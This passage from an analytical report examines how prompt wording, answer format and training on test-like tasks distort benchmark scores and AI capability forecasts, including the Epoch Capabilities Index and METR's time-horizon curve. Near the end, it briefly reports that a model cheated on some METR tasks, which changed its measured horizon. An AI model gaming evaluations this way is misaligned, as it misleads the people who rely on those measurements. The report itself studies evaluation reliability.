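One reason is that different changes affect different parts of a model. Rosenthal and colleagues trace some of the format effect to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into units for the model. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the model never receives "A" as a separate unit, even though it must answer "A". Several models did worse in formats where this happened. Gemma 3's tokenizer keeps the label separate in all 48 formats, and Gemma 3 varied least in the main comparison. Adding parameters does not change the tokenizer, so it won't necessarily fix this kind of problem.

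Instructions that alter the task can affect capable models more than weak ones. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested ten models that accept images with 61 prompts, including one that asks the model to act as a careless student who often overlooks details. That prompt should lower a model's score only if the model follows it. The study found that the two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were more sensitive to phrasing than the open ones. Part of that difference may come from the commercial models following instructions more closely, which is not a failure to understand equivalent questions.

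A ceiling on scores can also make sensitivity appear to decline. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave one model 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and had another model rate the replies out of 100. Instructions with higher average ratings had less variable ratings, and a straight line explained 70% of the variance. They call this a scaling law, but they compared instructions, not models. Some of the pattern would arise on any scale with an upper limit. The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 100 can be as high as 50 when they average 50, but at most 22 when they average 95. On a benchmark close to saturation, better models' scores will therefore vary by fewer points, whether or not the models are less sensitive to rewording.

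The choice of summary statistic matters as much as the choice of scale. Thakur and colleagues' count of lost and gained answers tends to make strong models look fragile, for the arithmetical reasons given earlier. The average worst drop makes strong models look robust when weak ones sometimes fail to produce a readable answer. A signed gap in logits largely avoids both problems, but few studies report enough data to calculate one.

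*Promptception* is one that does. It gives each model's score with a simple baseline prompt and its average over the 61 prompts, after removing the highest and lowest tenth. For three sizes of InternVL2.5, an open model family, the gaps on the image benchmark MMStar were:

| Model | Baseline prompt | Average over prompts | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 1B | 50.0% | 43.6% | 6.4 | 0.26 |
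| InternVL2.5 8B | 62.5% | 61.6% | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 68.5% | 67.2% | 1.3 | 0.06 |

The gap shrinks here, mostly between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The improvement from the smallest to the largest model is 0.78 logits with the baseline prompt and 0.97 averaged over prompts, so a curve through the baseline scores understates the improvement by a fifth. The gap also falls with size on the two other benchmarks, from 3.5 to 1.4 points on MMMU-Pro and from 2.2 to −0.5 on MVBench.

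GPT-4o's gap was negative on all three benchmarks, between −0.07 and −0.17 logits. Ismithdeen and colleagues suggest that commercial models benefit from detailed instructions, which the plain baseline lacks. Some of the 61 prompts do more than reword the question, so these gaps only approximate the effect of wording.

### Demanding formats and small models

The InternVL2.5 result fits an earlier finding about formats that are hard to follow. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether weaker language models lose more than stronger ones when a test makes extra demands. The idea comes from research on children. A child may understand a word long before being able to say it, so a test that requires speech underestimates comprehension.

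They tested the same abilities in two ways in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. First, they compared having a model write the answer with checking whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Second, they compared asking a model which of two sentences was more grammatical with directly comparing the probabilities it gave them. They made this second kind of comparison for predicting the last word of a passage too.

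For most tasks, the researchers measured the gap as the logit of the score in the easier format minus the logit of the score in the demanding one. The gap tended to shrink as models grew. This relation was statistically significant for number puzzles, grammar and word prediction, but not for trick questions like the coat problem. In the Pythia family, the gap stayed fairly flat on several tasks. The researchers also tested ten snapshots of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, from different points in its training, and its abilities showed up earlier in the easier formats.

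When sensitivity to format shrinks as models grow, the choice of format changes the slope of a scaling curve. Suppose a small model scores 50% in an easy format and 20% in a demanding one, while a large model scores 80% and 70%. The improvement is 1.39 logits in the easy format and 2.23 in the demanding one. A forecaster using the demanding format would see progress 1.6 times as fast, because the curve combines growth in the ability being tested with growth in the skill of handling the format.

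Guessing accounts for some of the effect. A model that knows nothing can get 50% when it chooses between two answers but close to 0% when it has to write one, so the gap is largest for weak models even if format has no other influence. The grammar test avoids this problem because both versions offer two choices, and the gap still shrank there, though with a p-value of only 0.046. Unlike current models, none of the models tested had received instruction training, which teaches a model to respond to requests, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current models. Letting a model choose an answer instead of writing one is also a bigger change than rewording the question.

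The results for InternVL2.5 and for Hu and Frank's models both show that weaker models depend more on an easy format, but they imply opposite errors in a trend. An easy published format inflates the weakest models' scores most, which makes the published curve too flat, while a demanding one lowers their scores most and makes the curve too steep.

### Whether reasoning helps

Step-by-step reasoning might reduce sensitivity by letting a model restate a badly worded question before answering it. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 by adding typos and extra spaces to questions and deleting small words. These changes lowered the model's accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% when it wasn't asked to reason, and from 93.0% to 90.6% when it was. Asking for reasoning reduced the loss from 2.79 points to 2.38, which they describe as a 17% reduction.

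Most of that reduction disappears when the loss is measured in logits, at 0.33 without reasoning and 0.32 with it. On that scale, reasoning raised scores on both versions of the questions by almost the same amount, so by itself it would shift a trend upward with little effect on the wording bias.

These scores are higher than the 78.6% in the main comparison. The reasoning analysis counts every question equally, so large benchmarks such as MMLU dominate, and it omits questions for which the program could not find an answer. In the main comparison, the same three changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points. Unreadable answers may explain some of the extra loss compared with the reasoning analysis.

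The researchers also had GPT-5 rate the quality of the reasoning. Ratings fell by about 2 points out of 100 when the question contained errors, and reasoning that led to correct answers tended to be rated higher. They conclude that reasoning protects a model only if the errors do not also disrupt the reasoning. However, GPT-5 was shown the correct answer, so it may have rated some reasoning more highly because it led to that answer.

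Prompting a model to work in steps is different from training it to reason at length, so the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 does not measure the effect of such training. GPT-5 ran with most of its reasoning turned off. The comparison of average worst drops therefore cannot show whether the newest reasoning models are less sensitive.

### Successive generations

Model size is an imperfect substitute for release date. The three Qwen3 models came out together, so comparing them shows the effect of size within one generation. A capability trend usually follows the best model available at each date, and later models differ from earlier ones in training data, tokenizers and instruction training as well as size.

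*Brittlebench* includes one pair of models that differ in age but not in size. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B a few months after Llama 3.1 70B. The newer model led by 1.7 points on the published wording and by 6.9 with padding around the prompt, but trailed by 1.2 on the paraphrases. It trailed on the paraphrases only when the prompt had no solved examples; with them, it led by 6.7 points.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested the same three prompts on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5. One asked for step-by-step work, and another added strict rules, including a ban on outside common sense. On GSM8K, the strict prompt beat the step-by-step prompt by 2 points on GPT-4o mini and 4 on GPT-4o, but trailed it by 2.4 on GPT-5. In logits, the strict prompt's advantage was 0.27, 0.89 and −0.52, respectively. A trend measured with the strict prompt alone would show GPT-5 scoring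 below GPT-4o.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. Khan tested the two older models on only 100 problems, and the GPT-4o result rests on a net difference of four problems. He ran each prompt once. His answer-reading program looked first for the phrase "Final Answer:", which only the strict prompt requested, so it may have read replies to that prompt more reliably. The paper also labels its GPT-5 version with a date in October 2024, ten months before the model's release, which leaves some doubt about which model he tested. The prompts are also not equivalent, because banning common sense can change how a problem should be read.

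The 34-model comparison in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* is a better basis for measuring change over time, but it stops at November 2024. The size and generation comparisons described here extend to late 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller GPT-5.2 models, but none follows one developer's leading models through several generations with a fixed set of checked paraphrases.

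Without such a series, the estimated drift depends heavily on which models a forecaster compares. The paraphrase gap in *Brittlebench* rises by about 0.3 logits a year from Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), but by about 0.08 a year from the same Llama model to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The invented curve climbs 0.505 logits a year, so wording would account for more than half of the apparent progress at the first rate and about 15% at the second.

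## Format familiarity and the apparent progress of newer models

Rates of drift estimated from pairs of models vary so much that a forecaster needs a larger sample. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, fitted a trend to 56 models, then refitted it after removing the effect of task familiarity. Their analysis comes closest to a published capability trend corrected for format.

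Models become familiar with a task in several ways. Some developers mix questions and answers into a model's pretraining text. Others try several mixtures of training text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores, as Google did for Gemma and Meta for Llama 3. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top tenth of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard these practices as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

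### Old and new models at equal compute

The 56 models were all base models, which have had no separate instruction training. They ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers split them at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention these practices at about that time. They then fitted

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + δ · N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, and c is the point on the log-compute scale where scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so δ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

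The researchers then gave every model the same practice by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the two groups differed by about half a point on each benchmark, and neither difference was statistically significant. The older models had gained far more, and some that had been scoring at the level of guessing improved by more than ten points.

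The result is more precise for MMLU than for GSM8K. A second analysis, with a more flexible curve for compute, put the newer models' remaining lead at −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. A real lead of six points on GSM8K would still fit the data.

Moving the dividing date two months either way did not change the pattern, nor did giving the newer models the most favourable learning rate, a setting that controls how strongly each example changes the model. When the models were split by training language instead, those trained on both English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K, and the same practice removed that lead too. The two splits overlap, but several of the bilingual models date from before November 2023, so the lead seems to depend more on training data than on date.

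Practice also changed which models looked best. Beforehand, the Qwen 1.5 family was ahead of Llama 2, and no model in the older Pythia family did better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed similar curves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking.

When the researchers fine-tuned the older models on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, the compute at which MMLU scores rose above guessing fell from about 10²² operations to 6 × 10²⁰. A straight line in log compute then explained 95% of the variance in scores, up from 63%. A forecaster who tested small models without this fine-tuning would have seen scores flat at 25%, with no trend to extrapolate.

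### Recreating the lead

If practice explains the newer models' lead, older models given practice should outscore those without it by a similar margin. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning the older models that had at least as much compute as the smallest newer one, and comparing them with the untouched versions. The fine-tuned versions scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. These margins are slightly larger than the newer models' lead, as one would expect if some newer models had had little practice. When the researchers then fine-tuned both older and newer models, the difference between the two groups shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

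A classifier trained to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and score was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. After the older models were trained on practice questions, its accuracy fell to about 52%, barely better than chance.

This experiment shows that practice alone can create a lead as large as that of the newer models. It can't show how the newer models got their lead, since better training text might have produced an equal one. The earlier result that the same fine-tuning did little for the newer models strengthens the evidence for practice.

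### The same questions in two formats

The second check involves no extra training and presents four-option questions in two ways. In sentence completion, the evaluator gives the model the bookshelf problem without any options, then measures the probability the model assigns to "168 mm", "178 mm", "188 mm" and "198 mm" as continuations. The most probable one counts as its answer. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all four options with their letters, and the model has to pick the correct letter, C.

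Evaluators usually use sentence completion for ARC and for HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recast both as multiple choice, and did the reverse with MMLU. The table shows the difference between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Sentence completion | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
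|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The questions and right answers are the same in every column. The differences between newer and older models are statistically significant only in the middle column, where the newer models did better. On ARC, newer models were no better than older ones unless the options had letters beside them.

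Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised ARC answers should have an advantage in sentence completion too. The practice questions were prepared for MMLU, yet they removed the lead on ARC and HellaSwag, so the models needed practice with the format rather than the subject.

Multiple-choice questions let a model compare the options and rule some out, which sentence completion doesn't allow. Some of the newer models' lead may therefore come from a real skill in weighing alternatives. MMLU scores are also lower and closer together under sentence completion, which would shrink any lead measured in points, though probably not from 6.8 to 0.8.

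This interaction between model and wording follows release date, so it biases the slope of a forecaster's trend. Near a score of 50%, 12 points is about 0.48 logits, almost as much as the invented curve climbs in a year. A set of paraphrases that all keep the lettered options would miss this bias, because older models are at the same disadvantage under every paraphrase and the measured wording gap can be zero.

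The adjustment works less well when the practice doesn't match the test. On GPQA and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, newer models led by about 1.5 points, and practice reduced this to 0.2 or less. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the lead only fell from 3.6 points to 2.4 and was still significant. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. On the hardest MATH problems, the lead fell from 1.6 points to 1.3 and was still significant. The remaining leads may reflect real progress or familiarity that the practice failed to equalise.

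Among 36 chat and instruction-trained models, the newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K before practice, and by 0.1 and 2.7 after it. Instruction training alone had evidently not prepared older and newer models equally for these benchmarks.

### Practice without a training set

Giving all models equal practice before testing them is now called train-before-test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, using each benchmark's own training questions. The average rank correlation between benchmarks (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and rankings agreed more closely for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The researchers had excluded six benchmarks because of fine-tuning problems, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of models, so the method may work less smoothly in general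 than these figures suggest.

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute data affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked solutions. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the collection, which is as large as many of the differences the adjustment is meant to remove.

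Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The first stage uses a single question with a known answer, mainly to teach the model the format. In the second stage, the model generates 32 answers to each benchmark question, and training rewards the most common one, whether or not it is correct. This stage never uses the answer key.

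Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. After alignment, the difference nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's reasoning, kept a consistent advantage, so it had evidently gained more from its training than familiarity with the format.

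A Llama model with 3 billion parameters shows how large the effect can be.

| Benchmark | Version | Published score | Score after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Base | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| MATH500 | Fine-tuned | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| OlympiadBench | Base | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| OlympiadBench | Fine-tuned | 14.7% | 12.5% |

A lack of mathematical ability does not explain the model's 0.6% score, since it can reach 40% with so little help. The remaining gaps are small in percentage points, but they amount to 0.23 and 0.30 logits, or six to seven months on the invented curve. The fine-tuned version also scored lower after alignment than in its published results. Wang and Heckel took the published scores from the original papers, so differences in set-up probably contribute to the "before" gaps, including the 27-point one.

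The method's results varied by less than 1% when Wang and Heckel changed the single starting question. This isn't directly comparable with the 16%, because the second stage always used the same benchmark questions, whereas the supervised runs used entirely different training sets. Training on the test questions could cause overfitting, so Wang and Heckel also aligned models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores were almost the same.

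Alignment can also fail badly. On a benchmark of hospital cases, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because unanimous answers always win a majority vote. With both stages, another small model, Gemma-3-1B, improved from 21.9% to 42.3% on the same benchmark. The method doesn't suit programming tasks, where agreement between answers is a poor sign of correctness, and Wang and Heckel have not tried it on agent benchmarks.

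### Whether practice adds ability

Equal scores after fine-tuning could mean that the models already had equal ability, or that the fine-tuning taught the weaker ones what they lacked. The first explanation is more convincing for MMLU. Wang and Heckel note that the practice questions are mostly reading comprehension, which would teach few of the facts that MMLU tests. The newer models' lead also nearly disappears when the models are tested by sentence completion, without any fine-tuning.

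GSM8K has no such second check. Its practice set contains 600,000 mathematics problems, and training on them could well make a model better at mathematics. Some of the newer models' 19-point lead may therefore have reflected real ability, which the older models then acquired during the experiment.

In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer indirect evidence that fine-tuning mostly reveals differences between models instead of creating them. Before any fine-tuning, they measured each model's perplexity, which is lower the better the model predicts ordinary text. The rank correlation (τ) between perplexity and performance after fine-tuning was 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for instruction-trained models. Both figures concern only the order of the models, so they don't rule out that fine-tuning made all the models more capable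 by the same amount.

Reinforcement learning with one labelled question supplies much less new information, but it may change what the score measures. Rewarding the most common answer teaches a model to give that answer more consistently. The aligned score is then closer to the model's majority-vote score than to its ordinary average score. A base model with scattered answers gains the most.

Whether to remove the effect of format familiarity from scores depends on what is being forecast. MMLU is supposed to test knowledge, so skill with lettered options is irrelevant. But a forecast of when an AI system will do a job reliably, without further training, should count the ability to follow an unfamiliar format as part of the job. Zhang similarly distinguishes direct scores, which show which model works best now, from scores after practice, which show which one adapts best.

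### From equal compute to release dates

The regression compares models with the same compute, but a curve of scores against date also rises because developers use more compute each year. The largest training runs in the sample don't show that growth. The researchers estimate compute by multiplying parameters by training text, which gives about 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama 3 8B, the most of any newer model, and about 8 × 10²³ for the older Llama 2 70B. After practice, scores still rose steadily with compute, so larger training runs would still have pushed the curve upward.

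The researchers plotted the best score at each level of compute and measured how much the newer models had improved on it. After practice, the improvement shrank about sixfold on MMLU and fivefold on GSM8K. Those factors describe progress per unit of compute, so it would be a mistake to divide the slope of a curve of scores against date by five or six. Even at equal compute, the newer models had a practical advantage that the scores don't show. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters, so it is much cheaper to run.

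Familiarity can still distort a date curve that spans the change in training practices. Suppose the multiple-choice format understates the first two models on the invented curve by 0.3 logits, about the size of the MMLU lead near a score of 50%, and doesn't affect the last two. Correcting the early scores lowers the slope from 0.505 to 0.385 logits a year, and the line reaches 90% six months later than before. If the understatement were 0.77 logits, the equivalent of the GSM8K lead, the delay would be about two and a half years, although part of the GSM8K lead may reflect real ability. Hu and Frank's results imply a bias in the same direction for demanding formats and small models.

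The correction matters even to a forecaster who only wants to predict the published score. Learning a format raises scores once, but a trend line fitted across that rise projects it to continue. Starting the series after the rise would avoid the problem, provided that familiarity had stopped growing by then. The study's newest models date from June 2024, so its data can't establish that it had. A new kind of benchmark may also cause another such rise as developers begin to train for it.

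Few forecasters could make the correction for the models that matter most to them. Both kinds of practice require access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which the developers of leading closed models rarely give outsiders. Sentence completion requires the probabilities a model assigns to given texts, which commercial services often withhold. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that if a developer trains a model on private task data, the effect could be hard to offset, because nobody else can give other models the same practice. Computing time is an obstacle even for open models. Fine-tuning the 56 base models took about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, 25 times as long as evaluating them.

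## Where wording enters published capability curves

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted their own trend in order to correct it. Forecasters rely more on three other kinds of curve: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; and curves through record scores on single benchmarks. None of these corrects for wording. Each averages over benchmarks, tasks or models, which removes some wording effects but not others.

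### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the index, using the method that Ho and colleagues describe. It assumes that

logit of model m's score on benchmark b = a(b) × [C(m) − D(b)]

Here C(m) is the model's capability and D(b) is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope a(b) measures how fast scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The researchers fit the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The fit does not use release dates, so the trend appears only when the capabilities are plotted against them.

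The fit handles a wording effect differently depending on which models and benchmarks it applies to. If a benchmark's wording helps every model equally, D(b) absorbs the effect, so the benchmark looks easier than it is and the capability estimates don't change. If the wording helps only one model on one benchmark, part of the effect goes into C(m), but the model's other benchmarks dilute it. If a model benefits on all its benchmarks, because it handles unusual answer formats well or its developer prepares every prompt with care, the effect is not diluted and the model looks more capable.

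In the paper, frontier models gained 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If every benchmark had a slope of 2, this would be 1.1 logits a year. The average model has about seven scores. If wording affected each score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, the error in the model's estimated capability would be about 0.04 units, or less than a month of progress. If wording instead shifted all the scores together by 0.2 logits, the estimate would move by 0.1 units, or about two months of progress.

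Benchmarks near their floor or ceiling contribute little to either error, because the fit minimises errors in percentages rather than logits. When the slopes are equal, a wording effect on a benchmark where a model scores 95% has about one twenty-eighth of the influence it would have at 50%.

An effect distorts a trend most when it is shared by all the models from one period. Task familiarity may be one such effect, since the index includes MMLU, GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models' lead over older ones at equal compute depended on the multiple-choice format, so the bias depends on which format was used for the scores in the database.

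Epoch AI runs five of the benchmarks itself with consistent set-ups, but the scores from outside sources generally don't use the same set-up for every model. When Ho and colleagues had several scores for a model under different settings, they kept the highest, which adds the best-of-several bias described earlier. They acknowledge that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, and suggest that users give more weight to benchmarks they trust. That would help with a badly worded benchmark but not with an effect that the trusted benchmarks share.

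In the historical data, the trend's slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. Wording alone could produce this only if a shared gap had started growing by 0.34 units a year. On benchmarks with a slope of 2, that is 0.67 logits a year, more than twice the fastest paraphrase drift that *Brittlebench* suggests. On benchmarks with a slope of 1, it is about the same as that drift, an estimate that rests on a doubtful GPT-5 result. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, though it could account for some of it.

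The published index uses a different scale from the paper. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart in the paper and about 24 points apart on the index, so 14 points on the index is roughly 0.6 units in the paper.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, which take from about a second to 30 hours. They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted

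logit of the chance of success = k × (ln h − ln t)

where t is the time people need for the task. The fit gives each model its 50% horizon h and a slope k, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A second fit, of ln h against release date, gave a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

A wording effect can therefore be converted into a change in horizon. The 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. Success rates of 50% and 80% are 0 and 1.39 logits, so k is about 1.39 / ln 5, or 0.86. If the published instructions raised a model's success on every task by 0.2 logits, its horizon would be overstated by a factor of exp(0.2 / 0.86), or 1.26. At 207 days per doubling, that is about ten weeks of progress.

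A gap that changes over time matters more than a constant one. If the gap grew by 0.1 logits a year, the corrected doubling time would be 229 days instead of 207. The longer doubling time is still within the published interval, but it adds nearly six months over eight doublings. Kwa and colleagues make the same distinction for errors in general. Starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, they calculated that halving every horizon would delay a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

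They also trust the trend more than any single horizon, because a sample of unusually easy or hard tasks moves all the models together. Instructions that are equally clear or confusing to every model would also move them together, but instructions that only some models misread would affect them unevenly. In one run, GPT-4o took a request for the tallest building in the world in 1972 to mean the tallest building completed that year. OpenAI's later o1-preview understood the request. Adding the word "standing" would probably have helped GPT-4o more, making the improvement between the two models look smaller. That would be a correction only if the forecaster doesn't want to count handling ambiguous requests as part of the ability.

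Most of the models used the same agent program, and its prompts were not tailored to individual tasks. But the researchers gave o1-preview and o1 different programs because both struggled as agents in the standard one. They also spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to get good performance.

The earliest points on the curve depend on a different format. GPT-3 completed none of the longer tasks, and the researchers assigned GPT-2 a score of zero on them without running it. Both models' horizons therefore come from 66 very short questions, some multiple-choice, on which GPT-2 scored 40% and GPT-3 scored 65%. This format may have understated what the models could do, as demanding formats did with Hu and Frank's small models. That would make the long-run trend too steep. However, the trend from 2023 onwards, calculated without the short questions, is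 faster than the long-run trend, at 172 days per doubling. Understated early results would tend to make the later trend slower than the long-run one, unless a real acceleration hid the effect.

The paper's sensitivity analysis varies the tasks, runs, models, statistical settings and human times, but not the wording of the tasks. Those five sources of error alone gave an 80% interval about two years wide, centred on mid-2029, for the date when models reach a one-month horizon. The researchers caution that systematic biases could matter more.

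METR has updated the curve several times. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the whole series. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling problem, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about as much as removing a wording gap of 0.2 logits would. In May 2026, it said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

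### A rival curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit an S-shaped curve as well as an exponential one. Their fit to 15 frontier models puts the inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. They present this fit as a demonstration that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast of their own.

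The S-curve would respond to wording differently from METR's exponential. It was fitted by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fitted its curve to the horizon's logarithm. A 26% error is half a second for GPT-2, which has a two-second horizon, and 29 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which has a 110-minute horizon. The S-curve therefore depends mostly on the newest few models and very little on the oldest, so wordings that happened to suit two or three recent models could move its inflection point. Because the two curves were fitted on different scales, comparing their squared errors, 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, is weak evidence of which is right.

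An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. Since o3 came out two months before the fitted inflection, the implied ceiling is only a few hours. METR has since measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, on a revised set of tasks. That rules out this plateau, but the broader criticism still holds, because early data can fit several curves that later diverge.

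### Rewording an agent's task

In a published comparison, METR changed the instructions of one task, which asks for a fact from a collection of local files. The original prompt began "According to the AR report". Kwa and colleagues replaced this with a request to find the answer in one of the files in a folder. They also used random numbers as folder names and gave the files meaningless names.

| Version | o1's success rate | Human time |
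|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 24 minutes |
| Changed prompt and file names | 50% | 53 minutes |

Removing the name "AR report" from the prompt made the task harder for people and apparently easier for o1. The report was actually called "ARA report". With the original prompt, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more broadly.

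The researchers removed information from both the prompt and the files, so this is not a pure rewording. The 16-point gain is also uncertain. They describe about a hundred runs across the two versions, and if these were split evenly, the standard error of the gain is about 10 points.

The example does show that changing a task can affect both the task length and the success rate used in METR's fit. With a horizon of 39 minutes and a slope of 0.86, o1 should succeed about 60% of the time on a 24-minute task and 43% on a 53-minute one. It did much worse than predicted on the original version, which would lower its estimated horizon, and slightly better than predicted on the changed version, which would raise it, even though the underlying question was the same.

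Even a rewording that leaves the task itself unchanged can change how long people take to do it. In recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions or working out how to submit often took a quarter to three quarters of the time. Clearer instructions would shorten such tasks. If the models did no better with the clearer instructions, their measured horizons would fall even though their ability had not changed. To test the effect of wording on a time-horizon task properly, evaluators would have to time new people on the reworded version.

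The effect of wording is also hard to isolate on coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because a bug report contains evidence as well as a request. METR tried several models on problems from one of its own software projects. One of the reports included the full error message, with the path of the missing file and the command that had failed. Rewriting it as "the plotting step crashes" would keep the request but remove most of the clues. If a model's score then fell, nobody could tell how much of the drop came from the wording and how much from the lost information. A fair rewrite would have to keep every file name, error, example and statement of the expected behaviour.

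### Forecasts from record scores

Pimpale and colleagues forecast agent benchmarks in two steps. First they fitted a straight line through the Chatbot Arena ratings of frontier models against release date. A model counts as frontier if no earlier model has a higher rating. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score, using all the models they had tested:

logit of the benchmark score = e × rating + f

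In tests on past data, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points.

A benchmark's wording affects the second step but not the first, which uses prompts that visitors to Chatbot Arena write themselves. Wording changes f if its effect is equal for all models, and e if its effect grows with capability.

Selecting record-setting models inflates the scores in a trend, as described earlier. A record set by luck also excludes later models that are equally good but scored slightly lower. If two equally able models compete for each record at first and five compete three years later, random wording effects of 0.2 logits would inflate the records by 0.11 logits at first and 0.23 at the end, adding 0.04 logits a year to the slope. The two-step method avoids some of this bias when it uses only the researchers' own agent program, because the record rule then applies to the ratings and not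 to the benchmark scores. Their more optimistic forecasts added the best results from public leaderboards, which reintroduced selection into the benchmark scores.

Even the simple program gave different text to different models. Models that could not call software tools directly also received a worked example showing how to write commands and submit an answer. These were mostly older models, so the prompt varied with model age. The example may have removed a handicap rather than created an advantage, but the template still changed within the series.

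### Larger effects than wording

With the simple program, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The difference is 1.2 logits, or more than two years of progress on the invented curve. Such systems often use separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again, so wording contributes to the difference, along with the extra tools and computation.

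The time horizon also depends on choices other than wording. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The instructions were the same in all three cases. The table compares the effect of this scoring choice with the effects of other choices and of the hypothetical wording gap of 0.2 logits.

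| Choice | Change in horizon | Doublings | Months at 207 days per doubling | Months at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant wording gap of 0.2 logits | 1.26 times | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 4–6 times | 2.0–2.6 | 14–18 | 6–8 |
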